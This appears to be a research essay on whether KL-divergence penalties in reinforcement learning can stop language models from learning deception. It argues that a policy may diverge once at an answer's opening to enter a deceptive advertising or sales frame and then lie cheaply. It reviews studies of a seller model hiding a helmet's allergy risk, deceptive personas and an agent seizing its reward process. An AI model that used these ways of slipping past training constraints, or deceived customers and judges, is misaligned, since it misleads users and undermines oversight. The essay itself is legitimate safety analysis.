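Developers usually report the KL divergence as an average over a set of prompts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. Suppose a policy always writes deceptive advertisements in reply to 5% of prompts, perhaps those that ask about safety features, and matches the reference exactly on the rest. The divergence is 6.9 nats on the deceptive 5% and zero on the rest, so the average is 0.05 × 6.9, or 0.35 nats per answer. For 400-token answers, that is less than 0.001 nats per token.

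Li and colleagues prove more generally that the expected total divergence alone cannot be used to bound the largest divergence at a single token. In their example, the models differ by 1 nat in one context and not at all in any other. If that context comes up with probability p, the expected total is p nats, which can be arbitrarily small.

With a fixed β, averaging over prompts doesn't reduce the penalty for deception, because the objective averages the reward in the same way. On each prompt, the policy still faces a penalty of β × 6.9. The risk is greater with a KL budget that applies to the average, because the policy can concentrate its divergence on the prompts where deception earns the most reward. A budget of 0.35 nats would allow the policy in the example. A developer could find the problem by checking the prompts with the highest total KL.

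### What a total still guarantees

The total does limit how often a policy can deceive, because it cannot be below the minimum that the previous section gave for each frequency of deception. If p is the deceptive share of the policy's answers and ε that of the reference's, then

p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL(π || π_ref)

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference when we record only whether each answer is deceptive. The bound holds because discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence, a result known as the data-processing inequality. The bound also holds for averages over prompts, if p, ε and the divergence are all averaged over the same prompts.

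With ε at 0.001, a total KL of one nat allows deception in up to about 22% of answers. The table gives this maximum for other totals and other references.

| Total KL in nats | Reference deceives once in 1,000 | Once in a million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 53% | 26% | 17% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% | 27% |

A policy reaches these ceilings only if it copies the reference's mix of deceptive answers. Even so, the bound is weak against occasional deception. If the reference gives one deceptive answer in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the ceiling at one nat falls only from 22% to 6%. The bound is more useful against constant deception, which would take 20.7 nats with the one-in-a-billion reference.

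The bound requires the total KL divergence for a whole answer. If a developer used the average of 0.017 nats per token instead, the formula would give a limit of about 1% deceptive answers, even though 100% of the example policy's answers are deceptive.

### Choices and the text that follows them

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that KL penalties restrain long stretches of text more than they restrain brief choices. The paper studies models that solve a problem, check the answer and decide whether to try again. It divides the policy into a part that writes solutions and a part that decides whether to stop. A solution of L tokens adds L terms to the KL sum, while a decision adds one. If the terms are of similar size, the immediate penalty on the solution is about L times as large as the penalty on the decision. For solutions of 100 to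 500 tokens, that is roughly two orders of magnitude.

From this they argue that a KL penalty limits changes in what the model writes but leaves its decisions fairly free to change. Their experiments on multiplication fit the idea that reinforcement learning improves decisions. On problems harder than those in training, a model trained with reinforcement learning rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while a model trained to imitate worked examples rejected almost none. The experiments compared two kinds of training without varying the KL penalty, so they don't isolate its effect.

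Treating the choice of a frame as another such decision, with the advertisement as the text that follows, is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues studied arithmetic and did not consider frames or deception. Their assumption that the terms are of similar size also fails in the purifier example, where entering the frame adds 6.2 nats and everything afterwards adds 0.7. A decision that adds one term to the sum makes an immediate contribution that does not grow with the length of the answer, but that term can still be large. If the reference gives an opening token a probability of 0.002, a policy that always writes it incurs 6.2 nats at once.

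The analysis does fit the objection in another way. Zhao and colleagues note that a decision to try again also adds the KL divergence of the next solution. Similarly, the total divergence from choosing a frame includes the divergence on all the text that the choice leads to. For the advertising frame, that later divergence is small, so the choice can be worthwhile despite its high immediate divergence.

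### How programs estimate the cost

Training programs cannot add up the divergence over every possible answer, so they estimate it from answers sampled from the policy. The simplest estimate, *k1*, is the difference in log-probability between the policy and the reference at each token in those answers. Amini and colleagues point out that k1 is correct on average but varies widely, and can be negative although the true divergence never is.

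Rare tokens with large k1 values cause some of this variation. Suppose the policy opens 1% of its answers with a word to which the reference gives a probability of one in 100,000. k1 is 6.9 nats at that token whenever the word appears, but the true divergence at the first token is 0.059 nats. A batch of 64 answers has a 53% chance of not containing the word, in which case the estimate is −0.01. If the word appears once, the estimate is about 0.10. A developer who looked at a single batch could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

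Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact divergence at each position from the probabilities of all possible next tokens. In the example, every batch would then give 0.059 nats for the first token, whether or not the rare word appeared. The method still relies on sampled text for the later positions, so a batch without the rare word will not include divergence that arises only after it.

Methods that use less computation keep the probabilities of a few tokens and merge the rest into one group. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this underestimates the KL divergence by exactly the divergence inside the merged group. If a rare advertising word becomes more likely while other rare words become less likely by the same amount, the merged result doesn't change. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) corrects the shortfall by sampling one of the merged tokens and weighting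 it so that the estimate is right on average.

A good estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong training signal. GRPO commonly uses *k3*, which adds r − 1 to k1, where r is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Like k1, k3 is correct on average, but it is never negative. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly each estimate discourages the policy from writing a token. The correct strength is log(1/r). When a program puts k3 directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the strength is 1 − r, which never exceeds 1.

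For a token with a KL penalty of 0.07 nats, as in the slow entry, k3 in the loss pushes the policy back towards the reference with nearly the correct strength. For an abrupt opening token with a penalty of 6.2 nats, the strength is about 1 when it should be 6.2. When the policy writes a token that it has made much rarer than it is under the reference, such as the start of a sober answer, the push back towards that token can be far too strong. The net effect therefore depends partly on how often the policy still opens soberly. In mathematics training by Liu and colleagues, the policy stayed less close to the reference with k3 in the loss than with a version that had the correct strength.

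*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the k1 and k3 estimators, each subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. Only k1 in the reward gave the correct training signal on average. With k1 in the loss, the average signal was zero, so the program could log a KL penalty that did nothing to keep the policy near the reference.

Yao and colleagues identify another error in penalties that GRPO adds to the loss. An early token changes the text that follows, and therefore the divergence at later tokens. The correct training signal for the early token includes that later divergence, but the usual GRPO penalty includes only the token's own. For a policy that already generates lies, the correct signal would favour an advertising opening because it reduces the divergence of the later lies. The usual GRPO penalty leaves out that incentive, although the policy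 may still learn the opening if the judge rewards it.

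## Has a trained model been seen to pay once and then continue cheaply?

At least one trained model has done this. Besides proving the theorem about an idealised predictor discussed earlier, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model under a fixed KL budget. The model used much of the budget in its first few replies to establish a pattern of staying silent, then continued the pattern with little further divergence. Later work on reasoning and on refusals has also often found the divergence near the start of the answer. None of these studies measured deception.

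### A teacher who stops talking

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The policy wrote the teacher's lines, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The unmodified Mixtral was also the reference for the teacher's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the policy's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The rewards were summed, so a conversation with more replies could have a higher total reward.

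Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual KL penalty with a constant β. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised β enough to prevent this, the policy never started to learn. They therefore built a hard limit into the policy, a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. At each token, a small trained layer sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program then blends the layer's output probabilities with Mixtral's so that the divergence at that token equals this amount, if possible. The policy can diverge a lot at a few tokens or slightly at many.

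They trained three policies with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. In both settings the teacher learned to say nothing. A blank line from the teacher tended to produce a blank reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Cheerful replies could each have scored higher, but blank exchanges are so short that many more fit into 256 tokens.

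With 20 nats, the policy also switched the transcript from double to single spacing, which made room for still more exchanges. This switch again added divergence mainly when it happened. Ten nats were too few for the policy to make the second switch or reliably get blank replies, but it still used almost all of them to move towards silence. In both settings, a large share of the total divergence came in the first few replies.

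The design somewhat favours early divergence. At the start of training, the layer aims to use one sixteenth of the remaining budget at each token, which would use up half the budget within 11 tokens. Training can change that fraction, but the timing of the divergence is weak evidence on its own. The silence also lasted after most of the budget was gone, which is stronger evidence.

To check whether the teacher had got worse, Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows the share of comparisons that each side won, with 95% confidence intervals of ±2 to 5 percentage points.

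| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

They then retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens instead of 256, with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, but blank replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, yet the teacher gave blank replies more often with the larger budget. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of the total divergence.

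Neither budget is especially tight. By the minimum derived earlier, a policy with 20 nats could always be silent even if the reference were silent in only one of every 485 million conversations. The same budget would almost be enough for the sober lies in the purifier example, which needed 20.7 nats.

An always-silent policy can stay within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference produces silent conversations at least about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the policy is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict. This is a guess, since they did not count such conversations in the training data. Web text also contains blank forms and broken transcripts, which may make silence more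 common than they suppose, and the 10-nat policy was only partly silent, which requires less divergence. If they are right, a reference can make a behaviour far more likely than its training data would justify.

### Why near-maximal reward can have a bounded cost

Their theory also starts from the gap between a reference and the people it imitates. Suppose trusted people never take some action, but the reference gives it a probability of 0.001 because it was trained on too little data to rule the action out. The reference still models the people well, since KL(people || reference) is only 0.001 nats. A policy that matches the reference, including on this action, has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. A reference trained on honest text can therefore predict honest people well, while a policy close to it may still be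 dishonest.

Theorem 1, whose central idea came up earlier, extends this from single actions to whole strategies. In its idealised reference, known as Solomonoff induction, a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n). The proof uses these weights to limit the cost of switching to a high-reward policy:

1. Take any event E that has never happened before, such as the first email to a particular address. Each program s in the mixture has a longer twin s′ that runs s until E, then searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target just below the maximum, and follows it.
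2. The extra code must describe E, the reward function, the search, and a number that combines the target with the probability of the history so far. Call its length Δ bits. It is the same for every s.
3. Each s′ therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its s, and keeps that share until E.
4. Adding up over all programs, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the reference's total weight predicts the high-reward policy once E has happened.
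5. The reference then gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. The log ratio is at most Δ × log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit of extra code, however long the sequence.

(The published bound divides by log 2 where this derivation multiplies, which makes it about twice as loose but still true.)

This is the same ceiling of log(1/w) as in the advertising example, with the weight on the new behaviour, w, equal to 2^(−Δ). With 1,000 bits of extra code, about 125 characters of plain text, the ceiling would be 693 nats, far above the budgets in the experiment.

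More text from trusted people can increase the KL divergence that the switch requires, because the events that remain unprecedented take longer to describe, but the increase is extremely slow. Time alone supplies new events, since step one trillion has never happened before and "one trillion" is a short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Until such an event arrives, the policy can imitate the reference and use none of its KL budget.

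Besides assuming an idealised reference, the theorem shows only that a low-divergence, high-reward policy exists, not that training would find it. Its expected reward is based on the reference's own predictions of the environment. The theorem also doesn't prove that near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue for that separately, with the example of an agent that secures its reward by taking control of the process that delivers it. They also show that total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL, and they propose a reference that asks for help when it is unsure.

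The experiment tests only part of this argument. It supports the idea that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour its demonstrators would never show, and that training can amplify that behaviour. It doesn't show whether near-maximal reward generally comes from simple policies. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximising reward. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Cohen and colleagues describe current systems as too weak to show the theorised failure precisely.

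In the experiment, the policy wrote the first blank lines itself, which made further blank lines more likely under the reference model. This involved no unprecedented event, so the experiment is closer than the theorem to the case of a model that opens with advertising language. But it used one model without instruction tuning, one starting transcript, and a hard KL budget instead of the usual KL penalty.

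### Openings that lead to better reasoning

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured the divergence directly in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They trained two pretrained models on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They then had the trained models write answers and compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the original's at every position. The divergence peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards.

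Much of the change was that one particular opening became more common. In Olmo-3-7B, the probability of a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of "Alright" with a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58. By the bound from the previous section, these changes require at least 0.68 nats of divergence for Olmo-3-7B and 1.20 for Qwen3-14B. That is much less than the 6.2 nats for entering the advertising frame, because the original models already used these openings fairly often.

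When Wang and colleagues gave the original Olmo model the opening, its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. The opening raised Qwen's accuracy from 72% to 87%. In a separate test, the original Olmo model matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued openings the trained model had written. The original model could already reason well after such an opening, so training did not need to change the later tokens much.

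They also traced the effect to the training data. In a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of training. When "Chicken" was supplied as the opening, accuracy was 2.4% in the original model and 37.2% in the edited model, almost the same as with "Okay" in the edited model. This is good causal evidence that a few tokens can select a kind of text from the training data, which is an assumption of the mixture model.

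The same edit separated the KL penalty for entering the frame from the penalty for continuing in it. It cut the probability of "Okay" at the relevant position from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, so always writing it there would have incurred a penalty of 14.5 nats instead of 1.9. But when the researchers supplied the word, the model still reasoned well. Removing a frame's usual opening from the data can evidently raise the penalty for that opening without changing what the model does after it. Other openings may still lead to the same behavior, as "Chicken" did here.

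Wang and colleagues also found that the timing mattered. Accuracy was about 70% when they inserted "Okay" at the first or second paragraph, 23–30% when they inserted it at the third to sixth, and 38% with no insertion. Every insertion initially moved the model's internal state towards that of reasoning examples, but only the early ones kept it there for the next 128 tokens. If deceptive frames behave the same way, it might be hard to establish one with a single phrase after the model has begun in a sober tone, though a gradual change of tone could still work.

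Divergence from the reference model near the start of an answer doesn't always mean that the opening is useful. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) studied training in which a program checks the answers, and found that the most likely first token became even more likely during training. The first token influenced the content of the rest of the answer but was only weakly related to correctness. Training can evidently favour one opening over others that work about as well. To show that an opening lowers the KL penalty on later behaviour, one also has to test how the reference model behaves after that opening, as Wang and colleagues did.

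### Where safety training changes a model

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from refusals of harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then started the pretrained models' answers with similar openings and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful.

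| Opening supplied to the pretrained model | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any safety training, Llama gave harmless answers 97.9% of the time after the longest opening in the table. If that rate were the same for every instruction, always staying harmless after that opening would add only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. The fuller apology also worked much better than its first two words, as expected if each token adds evidence about what kind of text it is in.

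Qi and colleagues also measured the divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models at each token, and found it much higher at the first few positions than later. They say most of the "KL budget" goes to these first tokens. But they measured it on harmful answers written by another model, whereas the KL term in training averages over the policy's own text, and the safety-trained models almost never write such answers. The measurement therefore shows how little safety training changed the later parts of a harmful answer, not how much the models diverge over a refusal.

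They suggest two reasons why training would change only the opening of an answer. People who write example answers rarely write one that begins to comply and then refuses, so supervised training includes few examples of refusing later in an answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to answers that the model writes. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are almost no answers in which training could correct what follows a harmful opening.

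Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a more mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If a model is already nearly certain of the next token, training on that token hardly changes the model. They prove that if the pretrained model becomes nearly certain after the first few tokens of a response, training with small enough steps mainly changes its predictions for those early tokens. The proof covers supervised training and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It assumes limits on how sharply the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters.

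Real models are much less certain of the next token than the theorem requires. On 256 harmful instructions with prepared answers, the probability that pretrained Llama models gave to the next token rose steeply after the first positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, which fits the explanation. Lyu and colleagues regard probabilities around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, which is reasonable because there are many ways to word a sentence. But at 0.5 their formal bound is too loose to imply that later tokens receive a weaker training signal.

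Supervised training has no KL penalty, yet it can also concentrate a model's changes at the start of its answers, because little is left to learn from the later tokens. Finding this pattern in refusals therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty caused it or that the model learned to limit divergence. The penalty may still strengthen the pattern.

### When the divergence is spread out

The opening matters less if training makes the model decide later. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then a reply. Under the same instructions, the divergence between the models before and after training was spread over the positions where the assessment would appear, peaked around the usual position of the decision, and then faded.

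Ma and colleagues computed the divergence along an ordinary answer from the original model, written without the special format, and marked where the decision usually falls in other answers, so the peak was not measured at an actual decision token. Their direct test, which replaced the model's assessment with a fixed one, is more convincing. When the fixed assessment ended in "REFUSE", even the models without the new training gave safe replies in all 104 test conversations. When it ended in "COMPLY", the models with the new training remained much safer than those without it, so training had changed more than the choice between those two words.

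Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a clearer exception in *SAVeR²*. They trained reasoning models with separate rewards for analysing the safety of a request, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving useful advice. Divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts. The KL coefficient was only 0.001 for the smaller models, so the penalty for diverging was small.

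The rewards probably explain much of the difference. A pretrained model that has begun to apologise will usually finish the refusal, so changing the opening can be enough to satisfy a reward for refusing. But the reference model would seldom continue a detailed safety analysis with long reasoning unprompted, even after a suitable first sentence. The KL penalty after the opening therefore depends on whether the reference model, given that opening, already does what the reward requires.

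### The missing measurement

Deception may be harder to continue than silence or refusal. A blank line contains no claim, and a refusal succeeds whatever its exact wording. A deceptive answer has to include particular falsehoods, keep them consistent and convince the judge. In the purifier example, continuing added little KL because half of the reference model's advertisements were assumed to contain the false claim. If only one in 1,000 did, continuing would add 6.9 nats, more than entering the frame does.

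The choice of reference model may also matter. Mixtral, Olmo and the pretrained Llama and Gemma models had no instruction tuning in these experiments, so they were unlikely to return to the voice of a helpful assistant. An instruction-tuned reference might drop an advertising tone after a few sentences, or keep the tone but still be unlikely to make a false safety claim. Either would raise the KL divergence of a policy that continued to deceive.

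As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model under a KL penalty, observed it enter a deceptive frame, and separately measured the divergence on the opening and on the later falsehoods. The closest results each lack part of this. Cundy and Gleave trained models that lied under a KL penalty, but they compared values of β, which doesn't show how much an opening reduced the KL penalty on the lies that followed. G.'s comparison of role-playing voices measured the difference in surprise at each token, but it used prompts instead of training, and the characters were not trying to mislead anyone.

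## In which frames do language models say false things?

The purifier example assumes that half of the reference model's advertisements contain the false claim. For a real reference model, that share depends on which falsehoods the model has learned to assign high probability in each kind of text.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models infer from context whether a text's author belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group. Reliable sources on the web tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to recognise the group, called a persona, can predict whether an author will be right about a topic even if it has never seen that author discuss it. If this is correct, an opening that resembles an unreliable source could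 make falsehoods more probable on many topics.

They first tested this on Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions, using questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Its F1 score was about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable. The score rose as the probe's input covered more of the question.

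They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on unrelated questions. The table shows the share of answers they themselves rated truthful.

| Fine-tuning data | Held-out questions from the same set | Separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia | 15% | 45% |

Untruthfulness carried over to the second set, but the gain from truthful training on that set was within the margin of error. The first set is somewhat easy to game because many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer.

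To see where such personas come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. When some agents were reliable across all operators, the model extended an agent's reliability, or unreliability, to an operator that agent had not used in training. The results showed no clear pattern when each agent was reliable on a different few operators. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent was writing. This suggests the model computes both answers and then selects one, so a change of frame may only have to change which answer it selects.

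The arithmetic experiment marked each agent with its own token, whereas a real model has to infer the author from the text. Later work suggests that not every model does this readily. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed models a series of questions with answers, then asked new questions with two options each. Ten untruthful answers hardly changed any model's average truthfulness. Longer runs of untruthful answers made GPT-4 less truthful but not the other models, perhaps because only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

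Whether a model accepts a falsehood also depends on how the text introduces it. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, on 25 facts. When the prompt took a falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model went along with it on 18 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it on only one to four. An advertisement that mentions clean, gas-free air in passing might therefore incur a smaller KL penalty than one that discusses carbon monoxide directly. This extrapolates from an experiment on one small model in which the user supplied the falsehoods.

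### Fiction

The sentences in a story labelled as fiction aren't claims about the real world, so they can mislead only a reader who misses the label or takes part of the story as fact. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether a story changes what a model represents as true outside the story in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They included examples in which the user had asked for the opposite of every correct answer, so that the classifier wouldn't just track which answer the model was about to give.

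The classifier's results on questions related to the story hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma became conscious. These results are weak evidence because they come from only two stories, but they fit the view that labelled fiction contains many falsehoods and little deception.

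Invented material is riskier when a later question treats it as real. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models often recognised a paragraph about a made-up concept as fictional when asked directly, but when answering a question about the paragraph, they were much less likely to choose the option that the concept did not exist. A policy could exploit fiction if the judge made the same mistake, but it would gain little from an answer that kept reminding the judge it was a story.

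### Role-play

In role-play, the model speaks as a character and makes claims directly to the person it is talking to. Someone who asked for the role-play can discount these claims, but a person who joins later or never learns that the model is playing a character may believe them.

Lampinen and colleagues found much larger changes with conversations than with stories. In one scripted conversation, the model's character described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma answered 78% of questions about those claims correctly before the conversation and none correctly after it, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The classifier's results on the chakra questions also reversed, so the activations for false answers looked like those for true ones. The researchers had inserted Gemma's side of this conversation as if Gemma had written it.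 In another conversation, on machine consciousness, the change was similar whether or not Gemma wrote its own replies. This matters for the KL argument because the reference model also has to continue text that another model, the policy, wrote.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that most role-play changes much less inside the model. They studied ten historical figures and five typical characters of past eras, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct. For each one, they used 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, believed that a luminiferous aether carries light.

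A system prompt was enough to make the model give the character's identity in every check. But a probe trained to separate true from false statements still scored the character's false beliefs close to other falsehoods. The same was true after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. Sturgeon and colleagues then inserted a false belief as if it were the model's previous reply, and objected that many experts disagreed with it.

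| Training | Stood by the falsehood | Reasoned from it later | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 14% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Narrow training on harmful examples | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

On the probe's scale, 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on its self-descriptions. The last row concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow topic, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. That row uses different falsehoods, and its probe shift covers only those about historical atrocities.

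The first column bears on how long a deceptive frame can last. If a reference model stood by a false claim 14% of the time, a policy that always stood by it would add at least about 2 nats to the KL divergence at each challenge. At 62%, it could add as little as half a nat. The models trained on in-character answers often withdrew the claim while staying in character, so the voice can persist after the falsehood has gone. They stood by only 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected. A salesman's voice may likewise make exaggeration more likely, but not every kind of lie.

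The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. The studies used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues used conversations that argued for their claims over several turns, while Sturgeon and colleagues used prompts and training examples about a character. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

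### Sales

A sales pitch describes a real product to someone who may buy it. Customers expect some exaggeration, but they may still believe a specific safety claim, especially if they can't check it.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, set up a sales conversation about a product with hidden drawbacks, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model playing the seller received a full list of the product's benefits and drawbacks. The model playing the buyer had heard only a vague rumour of one drawback and asked about it over three rounds. One judge compared the seller's statements with the list and scored their honesty from 1 to 10. A second judge, without the list, rated the product out of 10 based on the conversation, and this rating was the sales score.

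The researchers gave the seller 20 different personalities, from one that would do anything to make a sale to one that valued long-term relationships. More honest sellers tended to get lower sales scores. The researchers then steered the model by adding a direction associated with honesty to its activations as it wrote. This generally raised honesty and lowered sales, but at a given level of honesty, steering gave better sales than changing the personality did. They plot the trade-off but don't report how much sales fell for a given gain in honesty.

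The worked example doesn't follow the general pattern. The product was a cycling helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users, and the customer had sensitive skin. Without steering, the seller first assured the customer that only a tiny fraction of users had any trouble. When asked again, it admitted that roughly 5% might have severe reactions, and in the third round it mentioned hospitalisation. It scored 4 for honesty and 3 for sales. With steering, the seller disclosed the allergy risk at once, and its scores rose to 7 for honesty and 4 for sales.

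The unsteered seller kept up its main denial for only one reply, though it later falsely claimed that a safer model was in development. The first reply alone would mislead a judge, who would learn of the danger by reading all three. A developer estimating how often the model deceives in the sales frame would have to decide whether to count the first reply or the whole conversation, since continuing the denial through every round could incur a much larger KL penalty than making it once.

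The experiment is relevant to the KL argument because it shows that an ordinary chat model can mislead a customer when it is told to act as a seller. But an honesty score of 4 doesn't measure the share of conversations that were deceptive, so it can't be converted into nats. Huan and colleagues also summarise an earlier benchmark, AI-LieDar, in which models were truthful less than half the time when truth conflicted with their assigned goals. That is closer to a rate, but the benchmark's scenarios were chosen to create such conflicts.

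Omission may be easier to produce than direct falsehood. When Huan and colleagues asked for lies of omission, they classified 96% of the replies as such. In a separate test asking for lies of commission, the figure was 75%. If a reference model complied at these rates when asked to lie, always complying would add about 0.04 nats of KL divergence for omission and 0.29 for commission.

### Advocacy

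Advocates can mislead a judge by omission, especially when only they know the omitted fact.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) studied roles of this sort on Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3-8B. The eight deceptive roles included a spin doctor, a plausible denier and a cover-up operator, and the seven honest ones included a whistleblower and a fact-checker. The models answered ten questions in each role under two sets of instructions. Their average activations separated the two groups cleanly, and the default assistant lay close to the honest group. This suggests that spin is some distance from an assistant's usual voice, although distance between activations isn't KL divergence, and Mahadik and Skapars didn't count how often each role deceived.

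*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) extended the set to 36 roles and four larger chat models. It also tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 27 scenarios where the model had an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. The model's average disclosure score was 0.48, where 1 meant full disclosure. Pushing it towards the deceptive roles, by adding the difference between the deceptive and honest roles to its activations, lowered the score to 0.20. Adding either of two random directions had no such effect. This is some evidence that adopting a deceptive role's manner makes concealment more common, though a single AI reader scored one answer per scenario.

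A frame that sounds evasive may still contain a good deal of honest text, though. Al Zami and colleagues looked at replies in which Llama denied knowing something. A detector built from roles that feign ignorance and their honest counterparts flagged 88% of the false denials and 95% of the honest ones. When false and honest denials had identical wording, the detector separated them no better than the best random directions did.

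Models also differ in how fully they adopt a role. A judge model rated 96% of Gemma's answers as clearly in role, compared with 69% of Llama's and 28% of Qwen's. Moving the role from the system prompt to the user's message and adding an instruction to stay in character raised Qwen's rate to 69%. The same opening could therefore set a lasting frame in one reference model and a weak one in another.

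When a model argues one side of a debate, it may not represent that side as false. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script in which two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious. The classifier results for Gemma swung back and forth as it took each side. The researchers interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. But consciousness is a poor topic for measuring deception, because people dispute which side is right.

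### Is a model that plays a liar deceiving anyone?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the answer is unclear. They focus on *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. An actor who plays a liar says false things without trying to fool the audience, and a model playing a deceptive role may be doing the same.

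The main example comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. One prompt casts the model as a guard who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described the guard's rigid posture and calm face, as if writing a scene. When asked, larger and newer models generally judged most MASK prompts unlikely to occur in real use. Telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it stop.

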